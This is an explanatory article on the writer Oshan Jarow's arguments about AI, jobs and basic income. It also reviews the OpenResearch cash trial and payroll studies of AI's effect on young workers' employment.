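# Oshan Jarow on artificial intelligence and jobs

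## Who is Oshan Jarow, and what has he written about AI and jobs?

Oshan Jarow writes about economics and consciousness. Until 10 January 2025 he was a staff writer at Future Perfect, the section of the American news website Vox that covers large global problems. One of his Vox articles, *Artificial intelligence isn’t a good argument for basic income* (2024), is mainly about artificial intelligence (AI) and work. In it, he urged supporters of basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) to stop basing their case on fears of automation. His other writing on work covers shorter hours, bargaining power and poverty, and hardly mentions AI.

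### Career

Jarow has a degree in economics and philosophy. According to his biography at National Observer, a Canadian news site, he has also hosted the Musing Mind podcast and helped open a fine-dining restaurant in New York's Hudson Valley. He was a fellow at Future Perfect before joining its staff, according to the profile he wrote for Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and projects.

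There he presented the Library of Economic Possibility, an online database of alternative economic policies and evidence on how they have worked in practice. Jarow founded it with Kasey Klimes. Its first outside funding was a $1,500 grant, which the donor announced in the Bento Society's *Introducing the Library of Economic Possibility*. The founders planned to open with three policies: basic income, land value taxes (taxes on land but not on the buildings on it) and worker codetermination, which gives employees a formal share in running their companies. Basic income and workers' power over their employers later became the main themes of his economic writing at Vox.

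On Superpeer, a site for booking video calls, Jarow described his essays, newsletter and podcast as attempts to join economics to contemplative philosophy, and asked how an economy could expand people's lives instead of contracting them. He discussed the same idea in an interview with Millerd, who hosts a podcast on unconventional careers, saying that economic insecurity narrows what a person is able to notice and enjoy. A writer with that view will tend to ask how much control people have over their time before asking how many jobs there are.

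At Future Perfect he covered guaranteed income (regular cash with no strings attached, often only for people on low incomes), shorter workweeks, meditation and psychedelics. He spent much of his time on the last two. The media database Prowly lists eleven of his Vox articles. Three are about meditation, three about mind-altering drugs and one about the brain's need for uncertainty. The other four are about the child tax credit, natural disasters on holiday, a figure in the "progress studies" movement, and AI and basic income. The list is a sample of recent work, so it gives a fair idea of the proportions but doesn't show exactly how often he wrote about employment.

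### Basic terms on AI and work

Writers on AI and jobs use several terms that are easy to confuse. A dental receptionist's job shows how they differ. Suppose the job consists of ten tasks of equal size, including answering the phone, booking appointments, sending reminders, filling in insurance forms, taking payments and calming nervous patients.

*AI exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could help with six of a receptionist's ten tasks, the job is 60 percent exposed. The figure doesn't measure how likely the job is to disappear. In *The future of work in an age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, the economist Daniel Rock discusses the difference between exposed fields and fields on their way to automation.

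*Augmentation* means using AI to help a worker do a task better or faster. For example, the receptionist has a program draft each insurance form, checks it, and finishes in half the time. *Replacement* means using AI to do the task instead of the worker, as when a voice system takes the calls and books the appointments with nobody at the desk listening.

*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or hiring because machines do the work. For example, a medical practice might dismiss its only receptionist, or have two and not fill the post when one leaves. A machine can replace a task without displacing anyone if the receptionist spends the freed hours with patients. Augmentation can lead to displacement, because two receptionists who work twice as fast can cover a desk that used to need four.

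Counting jobs also misses some of what happens to the people who keep them. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue that AI will change the value of human expertise, not simply eliminate jobs. At the dental practice, detailed knowledge of insurance codes might lose much of its market value once software handles the forms, while skill with frightened patients might become somewhat more valuable. They add that it is very hard to predict which occupations will do well.

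A *jobs shock* is a fall in employment too large and too fast for workers to move smoothly into other jobs. If ten thousand practices dropped their receptionists within eighteen months, that might cause a shock, particularly if clinics, hotels and law offices were all cutting the same kind of job. The same cuts spread over twenty years would not, and neither would a cut at a single practice. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traces disagreement over AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. Fast progress in AI does the most damage when job creation is weak.

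Jarow's own phrase is "technological unemployment", an older term that covers displacement and, in its more alarming uses, a jobs shock.

### Articles on working hours and basic income

Jarow has written little about AI and jobs. Apart from the 2024 article on basic income, two of his Vox pieces are relevant. The piece about the four-day week has one sentence on AI, and the piece about the economics of basic income does not mention it.

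The piece on working hours, *Why stop at the four-day workweek?*, appeared on 10 October 2023. Jarow claims that a shorter week will remain a perk, like free lunches at the office, as long as employers alone decide whether to grant it. He wants workers to have enough bargaining power to demand free time even when it doesn't benefit business.

Near the beginning of the article, Jarow names rapid progress in AI and automation, along with the disruption of the pandemic, as a reason people have again begun to hope that economic growth could bring more leisure. He does not estimate how many jobs AI could take or name any occupations at risk. In this article he treats automation as a possible source of free time and gives no hint that he expects it to cause mass unemployment.

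He bases the argument on the history of working hours. In American manufacturing, the average week fell from more than 70 hours in 1830 to about 40 in 1930. That year, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would soon face the problem of filling their leisure time. In 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a 30-hour week, with early support from President Franklin Roosevelt. Industry opposed it, and Roosevelt shifted his support to full-time employment at 40 hours. Weekly hours stopped falling around 1940, although productivity kept rising.

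The weak step is therefore the one from technology to leisure. If new machines let a workforce produce in four days what used to take five, the gain can go into a shorter week, higher wages, lower prices or profit. Jarow takes this history from Aaron Benanav, a sociologist at Syracuse University who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*. Benanav told him that strong unions once turned productivity growth into free time, and that in recent decades most of it has gone into profits and inequality. The same reasoning would apply to the receptionist whose software halves the paperwork. Whether the practice responds with shorter hours, a heavier load or a dismissal depends a good deal on what the receptionist can refuse. Jarow does not work through that case for AI himself.

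Jarow relies mainly on a British trial of the four-day week for evidence on shorter weeks. The trial ran for six months, ended at the end of 2022, and included 61 companies and about 2,900 workers. Average life satisfaction rose from 6.69 to 7.56 on a scale from zero to ten. Jarow calls this a jump of nearly 10 percent, which is the gain as a share of the whole scale. The increase from the starting level is 13 percent. Resignations fell by 57 percent compared with the same period a year earlier. Some months after the trial, 56 of the companies still had the four-day week, and 18 of those had made it permanent.

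These results are good, but they come from companies that had agreed to take part, and Jarow reports no comparison group of similar companies that kept to five days. They are weak evidence about the employers his argument concerns, those who would resist a shorter week. Jarow acknowledges that some companies may squeeze five days of work into four longer ones. The advocacy group 4 Day Week Global tries to prevent this with a formula of full pay and full output for 80 percent of the time, but he points out that keeping output up can mean losing the easy moments of a working day, such as a chat while the tea brews. He also cites a review of academic research on four-day weeks that found closer surveillance of employees, tighter performance measures and, for some workers, a benefit that may fade.

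Jarow describes two routes to shorter hours. Companies can adopt them one by one, as Henry Ford did with the 40-hour week in the 1920s. Or the government can require overtime pay after 32 hours instead of 40, which would give most employers a reason to treat 32 hours as full time. He thinks workers will have a say on either route only if they can walk away from a bad offer. Michael Konczal of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, told him this requires putting money in people's pockets, so that spending and hiring rise and employers have to compete for staff, and protecting the right to form unions. Benanav would add bargaining across whole industries, so that agreements also cover people whose own workplace has no union. Jarow includes unconditional cash and universal health care in the same scheme because they give workers what the economist Albert Hirschman called an "exit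 option". He was therefore already recommending guaranteed income in October 2023, for reasons unrelated to machines taking jobs.

Jarow is firm that workers need bargaining power, but much less sure that they will get it. He calls the future of worker power in the United States "deeply unclear", weighing a long decline in union coverage against low unemployment, rising pay for the worst-paid and that summer's strikes. He also grants that many Americans like their jobs and would not choose fewer hours. He is confident about the technology, and ends by quoting Benanav, who says that the technical means for a shorter week already exist and adds, "We just aren't organized enough."

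The second article is *Basic income is less radical than you think*. The website Basic Income Today reprinted it without a date and under the misspelled name "Oshan Jerow". Jarow treats events of 2021 as past, so he wrote it in 2022 or later. He argues that realistic versions of basic income would neither free people from work nor wreck the economy. The poorest would gain, people in the middle would pay about as much in extra tax as they received, and the rich would lose a little.

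His main numbers come from the economist William Gale, who modelled a payment of $2,500 a year for a single person and about $5,200 for a family of four, funded by a 10 percent value-added tax (a tax on purchases). In his model, after-tax income rose by about 17 percent for the poorest fifth of Americans and by about 5 percent for the next fifth. It barely changed for the middle fifth and fell modestly for those above. A larger basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year before the government taxed any of it back, and Jarow concedes that Congress would be very unlikely to pass it.

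He therefore writes sympathetically about the negative income tax, a guaranteed income that shrinks as earnings rise, which the economist Max Sawicky recommends to the American left as the realistic option. A 2021 proposal would have guaranteed $12,500 to each adult and $4,500 for each child, at an estimated cost of $876 billion a year. For a household with two adults, the benefit would begin to shrink at an income of $15,000 and reach zero at $70,000. If it shrank at a steady rate, a couple without children would lose about 45 cents of benefit for every extra dollar they earned in that range. Jarow discusses the administrative burden but not this weaker incentive to work, which economists who worry about guaranteed income would probably raise first.

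In the article, Jarow discusses employment only by asking whether people with a guaranteed payment would choose to work less. He does not discuss displacement, where employers no longer need them. He cites two economic models, one from the left-leaning Levy Institute and the more centrist Penn Wharton Budget Model, and reports that both project changes in employment and output of a few percentage points at most. He takes this as a sign that little would change, though a few points of employment in the US is several million jobs. His other evidence is the expanded child tax credit of 2021, in effect a temporary basic income for children, during which employment rates hardly changed. He calls that evidence "suggestive" and notes that a permanent programme might have a larger effect. He sounds surer about who would gain and lose, treating Gale's result as a pattern that holds for most realistic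 plans.

Jarow also quotes his Vox colleague Dylan Matthews, who said that the merit of a basic income depends entirely on how the government pays for it. Matthews, not Jarow, wrote the article *How “windfall profits” from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*.

### After Vox

On 10 January 2025, Jarow posted on Bluesky that it was his last day at Vox and that he did not know what he would do next. He had just finished a five-part Vox series on advanced meditation. He continued his Musing Mind newsletter, publishing an essay on awareness and wonder in February and one in April on "abundance", a political programme that American progressives were then debating. In his posts up to early April 2025, he announced no new article for Vox. Vox's later pieces on AI and jobs, such as Eric Levitz's *4 reasons why AI (probably) won’t take your job* (2026), are by colleagues and do not show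 Jarow's views.

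## Why does he think AI is a poor argument for basic income?

Jarow thinks supporters of basic income should argue for it as a way to reduce poverty, because that argument holds whatever happens with AI. He expects support based on fear of automation to fall if the predicted job losses don't happen. He also says that no basic income with a realistic chance of becoming law would be large enough to replace wages. He made the argument in Vox on 22 July 2024, the day the nonprofit OpenResearch published the first results of a large cash experiment started by Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI.

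### The argument of the 2024 article

Jarow rejects the view that AI will eliminate many jobs and leave the wealth it creates with a few owners, so governments will have to pay everyone an income. Altman had worried about this publicly for years. Jarow attributes similar beliefs to Elon Musk and to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "godfather of AI". Some people in the industry are more optimistic. Tamay Besiroglu is a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work within 30 years. The New Republic reports that he expects AI to create enough wealth for a basic income that would keep laid-off workers at a high standard of living.

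Jarow's first objection is political. He admits to being "conflicted", because fear of AI attracts far more enthusiasm for basic income than the evidence on cash payments does. Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around basic income as an answer to automation. But Jarow thinks people who want basic income as protection against AI will lose interest if they stop believing the forecast, whether because investors lose faith in AI or because it disrupts work no more than earlier technologies did.

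He offers no polling or historical example to back this up, but opponents of basic income have since argued as he feared. In April 2026 Semafor quoted one who put the cost of giving every American $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion a year, and saw no point in debating such a programme to solve "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". That objection would not apply to a basic income meant to reduce poverty, which already exists.

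His second objection is that the case for unconditional cash doesn't depend on AI. Jarow writes that even if progress in AI came to a "complete and eternal standstill", unconditional cash would still be a simple way to reach everyone in need, though it would require higher taxes. He prefers it to the current patchwork of means-tested programmes, which pay only people who can prove that their income is low. He claims only that it would reduce poverty, not that it would avert a dystopia or bring a life of leisure.

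His third objection is that the payment would be too small. Jarow cites an estimate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an American family of four needs about $104,000 a year to live on. At $1,000 a month per person, the family would get $48,000 a year, and only if the children received the full amount, which most proposals don't offer. He concludes that supporters who present basic income as the answer to mass unemployment are delaying the search for a real one. He mentions a few alternatives, including guaranteed jobs and more democratic control of the economy, but doesn't work out what any of them would cost.

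Jarow does not estimate the chance of mass job loss. He notes that some analysts think the AI bubble has begun to burst, concedes that AI might one day change work more than past inventions did, and adds, "Who knows!" He cites no research on AI's effects on employment. The researchers he draws on are the team behind the cash experiment and the sociologist Aaron Benanav, whom he quotes again on working hours.

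This uncertainty matters more to the first objection than to the third. If mass job loss were nearly certain, it would be a solid reason for a new policy and the worry about a failed forecast would disappear, but the payment would still be too small.

### The OpenResearch experiment

From November 2020 to October 2023, the trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Strictly, this was a guaranteed income, since only people on low or moderate incomes could take part. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments came from OpenAI, and research grants paid for the design and analysis. The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* quotes a blog post in which Altman had asked whether recipients would "sit around and play video games" or "create new things".

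*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, whose participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in ten counties in Texas, including the Dallas area, and nine in Illinois, including the Chicago area. Their household income in 2019 could not exceed three times the federal poverty line, and averaged about $29,900. Most joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Everyone began on $50, and a random draw then gave each person a one-in-three chance of moving up to $1,000, which raised average household income by roughly 40 percent. Because the draw was random, later differences between the two groups should reflect the money. About 96 percent of participants were still answering the main survey near the end, an unusually high figure for a study of this length.

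Recipients worked somewhat less and earned less than the control group. Vivalt and colleagues revised their paper in January 2026, and two of the three main effects are now larger than those Jarow reported.

| Effect of the larger payment | Jarow, July 2024 | Vivalt and colleagues, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income, not counting the payments | About $1,500 a year lower | About $1,800 a year lower |
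| Share of people in work | 2 percent lower | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Working time | 1.3 hours a week lower | 1 to 2 hours a week lower |

The employment estimate depends heavily on the data source. In surveys, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job, which is close to Jarow's figure. In employers' filings with state unemployment insurance agencies, the gap was 6.6 points. Those filings leave out some contract and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs. Their preferred figure of 4.1 points combines the two sources.

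Jarow describes the fall in hours as about eight fewer days of work a year, concentrated among young single parents, and is inclined to call it a success. By his arithmetic, recipients gave up $125 a month in earnings for five and a half hours of free time, the kind of choice he had wanted for workers in his article on the four-day week. But eight days is an average. Vivalt and colleagues find that most of the change came from people who had no job at all, often because they had left their main one, rather than from many people each taking a little time off. Periods without work lasted 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. Partners of recipients cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did.

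Supporters of guaranteed income often hope that cash will let people hold out for a better job, train or start a business. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting businesses but were not measurably more likely to start one. They spent most of their extra time on leisure.

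For every dollar of the payment, household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents, leaving families about 72 cents better off. This is the finding that best supports Jarow's own case. He reports that recipients spent an extra $310 a month, mainly on housing, food and cars.

Jarow is fair about the other results, which are less encouraging. The payments did not improve physical health. Stress fell and food security rose in the first year, but both gains faded. He contrasts these figures with interviews in which recipients said the money had cleared their minds and let them plan. OpenResearch recorded only nine interviews, all with volunteers, and Jarow acknowledges that people with good stories may have been more eager to talk. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the study, gave him another explanation. If one person uses the cash to find more work and another uses it to spend time with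 her children, they may both be better off while the average hardly changes.

OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024), published the same day as Jarow's article, quotes the researchers on whether basic income improves people's long-term prospects: "Our results provide support for both sides." This trial therefore doesn't justify Jarow's claim that the case for cash already has a sturdy empirical basis. It supports the narrower claim that cash lets poor families buy more of what they need.

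### Why the trial can't predict AI's effect on jobs

The people receiving $1,000 a month and those receiving $50 were looking for work in the same places at the same time. If AI had removed thousands of jobs in Dallas and Chicago, both groups would have faced the loss, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The trial measured how much people choose to work when they have more money, while forecasts of displacement concern how many workers employers will want.

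Conditions during the trial were also very different from those in a jobs shock. Vivalt and colleagues note that wages for low-paid workers were rising fast. A thousand recipients spread over nineteen counties were too few to change local prices or pay, and nobody paid higher taxes to fund the payments. Recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to maintain some connection to work. The commentary *Would a universal basic income (UBI) work?* calls the trial the best data available but notes many differences from a real basic income.

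The trial may still help governments plan for displacement. Recipients had more time to look for work and more money for courses, yet they did not find better jobs or earn significantly more degrees. If a receptionist lost her job to a voice system, $1,000 a month would help with the rent, but it might not get her into a new occupation. This evidence is indirect, because the trial did not select people who had lost jobs to machines.

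Jarow is pleased that none of the trial's papers discusses AI, despite the source of the trial's funding. He takes this omission as an example of how to argue for basic income.

### The case for basic income as a response to AI

Two months before Jarow's article appeared, Hinton told the BBC that he was "very worried about AI taking lots of mundane jobs" and had advised the British government that basic income was a good idea, according to Slashdot's *If AI Takes Jobs We'll Need Universal Basic Income*. He expected AI to increase productivity and wealth, but thought the gains would go to the rich and not to the people who lost their jobs.

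Jarow names Hinton but does not answer this argument about who gets the gains. The argument is harder to dismiss than a forecast of mass unemployment, because AI could move income from workers to owners while most people still had jobs. The futurist Martin Ford also argues that if consumers no longer get money from wages, they must get it from another source, or businesses will lack customers for what their machines produce. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarises his argument for a network of basic income advocates.

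Both arguments still depend on AI turning out to be very profitable, so Jarow's political objection applies to them in a weaker form. His point about size may be the better reply. A fixed payment gives people the same amount however rich the owners of AI become. Jarow mentions an earlier proposal by Altman that avoids this problem. Taxes on AI companies and land would go into a fund in which every citizen held an equal share, and the dividend would rise or fall with the fund's value. Altman has since put more weight on ownership. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. Hinton has also gone beyond basic income. He gave the one-word answer "Socialism" when asked how to share out AI's gains, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*.

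Supporters can also dispute Jarow's comparison of the payment with everything a family needs, which makes sense only if nobody in the family has a job. In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, the campaigner Scott Santens describes basic income as a stable floor and a dividend from AI, which people would receive on top of their wages. He was answering a Guardian columnist, but his point applies to Jarow as well. Suppose a couple earn $50,000 each, and each adult receives $12,000 a year. If one of them loses a job, the two payments replace almost half of the lost pay. If both do, the payments replace less than a quarter. Jarow is right about a world in which nearly everyone is out of work, but a basic income could help families a good deal if fewer people lost their jobs.

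*UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reverses Jarow's position. It argues that the United States already has pensions, health insurance and food aid for many of the people who need them, so a basic income would make sense only if machines matched human abilities. Jarow answers that existing programmes miss people, but in this article he doesn't say how many. The OpenResearch trial can't settle the matter because it compared a large payment with a small one, not with $1,000 a month spent on services such as health care or housing. Jarow concedes that policymakers who want to improve health might do better to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

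### Should governments act before a shock?

Someone who shares all of Jarow's doubts about the forecast could still want to prepare, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. On WBUR's *Is the rise of AI the best argument for universal basic income?* (2024), a repeat of a 2023 broadcast, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned that most managers were not preparing enough for the coming transition. A national payment system takes time to build, and people who lose their wages cannot wait for Congress to design one.

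Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a conditional case for income support. In an essay that Knight quotes, he writes that many workers will probably need long-term support if displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labour. He suggests funding it with taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. A law that began payments only when employment fell below a set level would still serve its purpose if the shock came late, so Jarow's warning about failed forecasts has much less force against such a plan than against a campaign that promises the shock is coming.

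Others think most of the preparation is done. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends unemployment insurance, which exists in all 50 states and pays out automatically as people lose their jobs, whatever the cause. A basic income would need a huge budget and a new system to run it. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that governments already know how to support people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes this easier. But unemployment insurance in the United States usually lasts about six months at most, and graduates who have never found a first job generally can't claim it. Unemployment insurance suits a temporary shock much better than the permanent one Amodei describes.

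Jarow's preferred course would provide some insurance against mass unemployment, though he does not make this point. If Congress passed a basic income to reduce poverty, the government would already have a way to pay everyone and could raise the amount when a shock arrived. Jarow says that separating basic income from automation would force people to think about what a good response to large-scale unemployment would be. The main gap in his argument is that he doesn't say who should prepare that response or how soon. A movement that stopped talking about AI might win more lasting support for cash payments without producing a plan for large-scale unemployment.

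### "Abundance is up for grabs"

Jarow wrote again about work and leisure in an April 2025 essay in his newsletter. In the subtitle, he urges progressives to help shape the abundance agenda, which broadly aims to make it easier to build and invent things people need, such as homes and clean energy.

In his post about the essay, Jarow complains that "the book" on the subject mentions shorter workweeks and shared profits only in passing, and that neither would follow from the policies it covers. He wants to add "an abundance of time & worker power" to the programme. He had made the same objection in his article on the four-day week. In *Against Time Inequality*, an even earlier newsletter, he called the unequal distribution of free time a root problem of modern capitalism and proposed an economy that would give people ownership of their time.

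Jarow's announcement of the abundance essay does not mention AI, basic income or job losses. Like Hinton's argument, the essay's concern with shared profits is relevant to AI because it is about who benefits when an economy produces more. But Jarow presents the essay as a proposal about time and power at work, and it gives no reason to think he had changed his mind about the chance of a jobs shock.

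## What does the evidence show about AI exposure, replacement and entry-level jobs?

Economists have found no sign that AI has reduced total employment in the United States. They have found a growing shortfall in jobs for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they disagree about how much of it AI has caused. The studies behind these findings appeared after Jarow left Vox in January 2025. Two well-known studies of AI and work were available while he was there, but his 2024 article on basic income cites neither.

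### What economists knew while Jarow was at Vox

The earlier of the two, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, March 2023), estimated how much work large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up. It started from a US database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Manning was also affiliated with OpenResearch, which ran the cash trial Jarow wrote about.

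Human raters and the GPT-4 model separately sorted the tasks into three groups. A task qualified as directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality, indirectly exposed if that would take extra software built around the chatbot, and not exposed otherwise. In the main score, a directly exposed task counts as one and an indirectly exposed one as a half.

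If a chatbot alone could halve the time for two of a receptionist's ten tasks, and new software could do the same for four more, the receptionist's exposure score would be (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 40 percent, because the software tasks count half. The score would be 20 percent if only the chatbot tasks counted, and 60 percent if the software tasks counted in full.

By the main measure, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The human raters put the 19 percent figure at 3 percent for chatbots alone and at up to 49 percent with every additional tool. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. No workers in jobs needing the least preparation had more than half their tasks exposed, but about a third of those in jobs needing considerable preparation did.

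None of these figures measures job loss. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between the technology helping workers and replacing them, and they did not predict when employers would adopt it. The raters also knew more about AI than about most of the occupations. Barbers scored as fairly exposed when minor tasks counted as much as major ones.

The estimate is also old, because the raters had the chatbots of early 2023 in mind. AI's score on tests of software engineering rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. But the estimate would have let Jarow describe which workers AI might affect without predicting mass unemployment.

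The other study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large American business software company as it introduced an AI tool. The tool read each customer's chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet.

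In the 2024 version of the paper, agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. In the first version, from April 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the gains at 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices. Jarow would have found these earlier figures for most of his time at Vox.

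This is good evidence of augmentation, but it comes from one company and is little help in predicting how many people that company will employ. If 100 agents each become 15 percent more productive, 87 can handle the same number of problems, but the company needs all 100 if the number of problems also rises by 15 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe the company's wages or its overall demand for staff. They thought the company might hire more novices, who were now more useful, or look for a system that could replace them.

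### The payroll study of young workers

Evidence on hiring came in August 2025, seven months after Jarow left Vox, when Brynjolfsson and two other Stanford economists released the first version of a study of payroll records. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. The economists ranked occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into fifths.

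Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This figure is unrelated to the 19 percent of workers in the exposure study. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

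The 19 percent is a relative figure and does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The more exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of the age group in November 2022, so the fall there lowered the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, and the group's total employment fell by only 1.9 percent. Employment grew in every older group over the same period, by as much as 11 percent for people aged 35 to 40.

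The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. This kind of displacement is hard to see because no one announces when a graduate isn't hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated replacement from augmentation using data from Anthropic, which classifies requests to its Claude model by whether the AI is substituting for a worker on a task or helping with it. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where people used Claude mostly for replacement, but employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers, in those where people used it mostly for augmentation.

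The pattern also weakens with age. When an occupation's use of AI for replacement was one standard deviation above average, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, but less than one point lower for those over 50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates know, than knowledge gained through practice.

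This would also explain how AI could help new call-centre agents and still make it harder to get hired as one. Customer support is among the occupations where young people's employment has fallen. A tool that gives a new agent the skills of an experienced one makes that agent more valuable, but it also lets the company manage with fewer new agents.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make clear in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the payroll study cannot show that AI caused the gap. Education is the biggest difficulty. Young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference fell to about 9 points when the economists accounted for the share of workers with degrees.

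The smaller figure is better if something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates. But AI may be hurting graduates because it can do what they learned at university. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect, and the larger figure would be better. The payroll data can't show which is right.

The ADP sample also has a larger share of large firms and highly exposed jobs than American employers as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. The result is therefore safer to apply to young office workers than to everyone in their early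 twenties.

### Did AI or interest rates cause the gap?

The main rival explanation is that higher interest rates made companies stop hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet proposed this in *Looking for the Ladder* (January 2026). Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, though their argument uses data that others can check. They were responding to the November 2025 version of the payroll study, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 16 percent.

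They argue that the decline started too early for AI to have caused it. In a database of 238 million American job advertisements, those for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates that March, and ChatGPT did not appear until November. Almost half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies. Few large firms could have rebuilt their work around a new and unreliable chatbot within six months.

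Iscenko and Curto Millet add that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, and it hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which they would not expect if AI were replacing juniors in particular.

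In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted part of this argument. Their stricter test compared jobs within the same company, so that a company-wide freeze would not count as an effect of AI. In that test, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other forces probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

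They rejected the idea that interest rates explain the whole gap. By their measure, the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. In the August 2026 version, adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged. But the measure is based on interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the rises of 2022 hurt software firms and banks, which are central to Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument.

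The later data are harder to explain by interest rates, because the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after rates had peaked. A long period of weak hiring could still shrink the youngest group, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where employers' reliance on new graduates can't be the reason. They also checked whether exposed occupations were simply returning to normal after a pandemic boom. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. Reversing the boom accounts for 13 points of that fall, leaving about 17 unexplained.

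Remote work is another possible cause, since it makes new staff harder to train. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in their payroll records, where the gap also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

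Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom therefore explain much of what happened in 2022 and 2023. AI is a more likely cause of the decline since 2024, when the tools were better and more companies were using them, but nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share of that decline. Results from the stricter test within companies also became less stable after the Stanford economists improved their data processing.

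### The whole labour market

Studies of the whole workforce are more reassuring. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* examined the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, which ended well after Jarow had left Vox. The share of people in highly exposed jobs stayed steady, when it should have fallen if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. Unemployed people also did not become more likely to come from exposed occupations. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but this faster change began before ChatGPT.

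The researchers compare their method to a test that would detect a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove. The payroll study may have found a problem that this method could miss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a serious problem for them barely changes the total.

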